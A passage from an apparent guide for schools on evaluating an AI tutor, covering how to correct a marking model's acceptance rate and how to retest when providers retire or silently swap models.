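Suppose the marking model accepts 90% of faithful replies and rejects 70% of unfaithful ones. If it accepts 84% of the tutor's replies, the corrected share of faithful replies is (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), which is 90%. If it accepts 60%, the corrected share is 50%. The uncorrected acceptance rate is therefore too low for a good tutor and too high for a bad one.

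The correction has a large margin of error. Suppose a teacher has marked 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful replies to measure the model's two rates, and the model then accepts 84% of 500 new ones. By Lee and colleagues' method, the true share of faithful replies could be from about 80% to 100%. If the teacher had instead marked 200 random replies and found 90% faithful, the range would be about 85% to 93%.

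For a few hundred tests, a teacher's marks are more useful than a mediocre model's. The model is more useful for sorting the replies so that the teacher sees the doubtful ones first, provided that the teacher also reads a random sample of those it accepted.

### Retesting when the provider retires a model

These results are specific to one combination of model, prompt, material and search settings. The school can choose when to change the prompt, material and search settings, but the provider decides when to withdraw a model.

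OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three months for specialised variants, though preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic gives at least 60 days, according to its *Model deprecations*. Google sometimes replaces a model while requests to the old name keep working, so no error alerts the school. On 8 October 2026 it retired Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it, and requests to the old name now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to that day's release notes.

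The table gives recent examples. The dates for Google come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements.

| Model | Announcement | End date | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | They fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | They go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
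| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | They go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

The sixty days for Claude Opus 4.5 include the Christmas holidays, which reduces the working time. Two weeks in the middle of a term would leave very little time to find a fault, change the prompt and test again.

The filters should work as before because they don't use the model, and a quick run of the locked-module tests can confirm this. Everything that depends on instructions needs a full retest. Jurkevicius and Hsu gave three OpenAI models the same prompts and search method. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini did about equally well, but the retrieved rules supported 48% of GPT-5 nano's legal claims, compared with 64% of GPT-5.1's. GPT-5 nano also cited the other plant's rules again in 4.1% of its reports.

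A new model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Two of the models the CourseChat team tried produced no visible text in any of the 12 checks. One used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning, and the other didn't work with the application's chat software. The first test of a replacement model should be whether students receive a reply.

When the school compares the old and new models, it should look at the tests whose results changed. Suppose the new model fails eight tests that the old one passed, and passes two that the old one failed. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the new model is worse. If all eight failures are leaked solutions, the school should still read them before it switches.

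A marking model can give the same work different scores on separate runs. When Jurkevicius and Hsu had the same reports scored twice, the average faithfulness score fell from 0.83 to 0.80. The marking model can also be retired, so the school should keep the teacher's marks and use them to check the replacement model.

Repeating a test exactly has become harder. Developers used to get more consistent replies by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much the choice of words varies. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its interface dated 21 October. A school should therefore run each test about three times and record a leak if any run leaks. When the school divides three by the number of tests, the three runs of one question count as one test. At about a cent per search, 900 runs would cost roughly $9, plus the price of the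 replies.

The school should keep the tests in ordinary files that it controls, because a provider can close its testing service. OpenAI scheduled its service, Evals, to shut down on 30 November 2026, and recommends moving to Promptfoo, a separate tool. The school can also use its files to run 20 or 30 of the tests automatically every week, which is the simplest way to notice that a provider has put a different model behind the same name.
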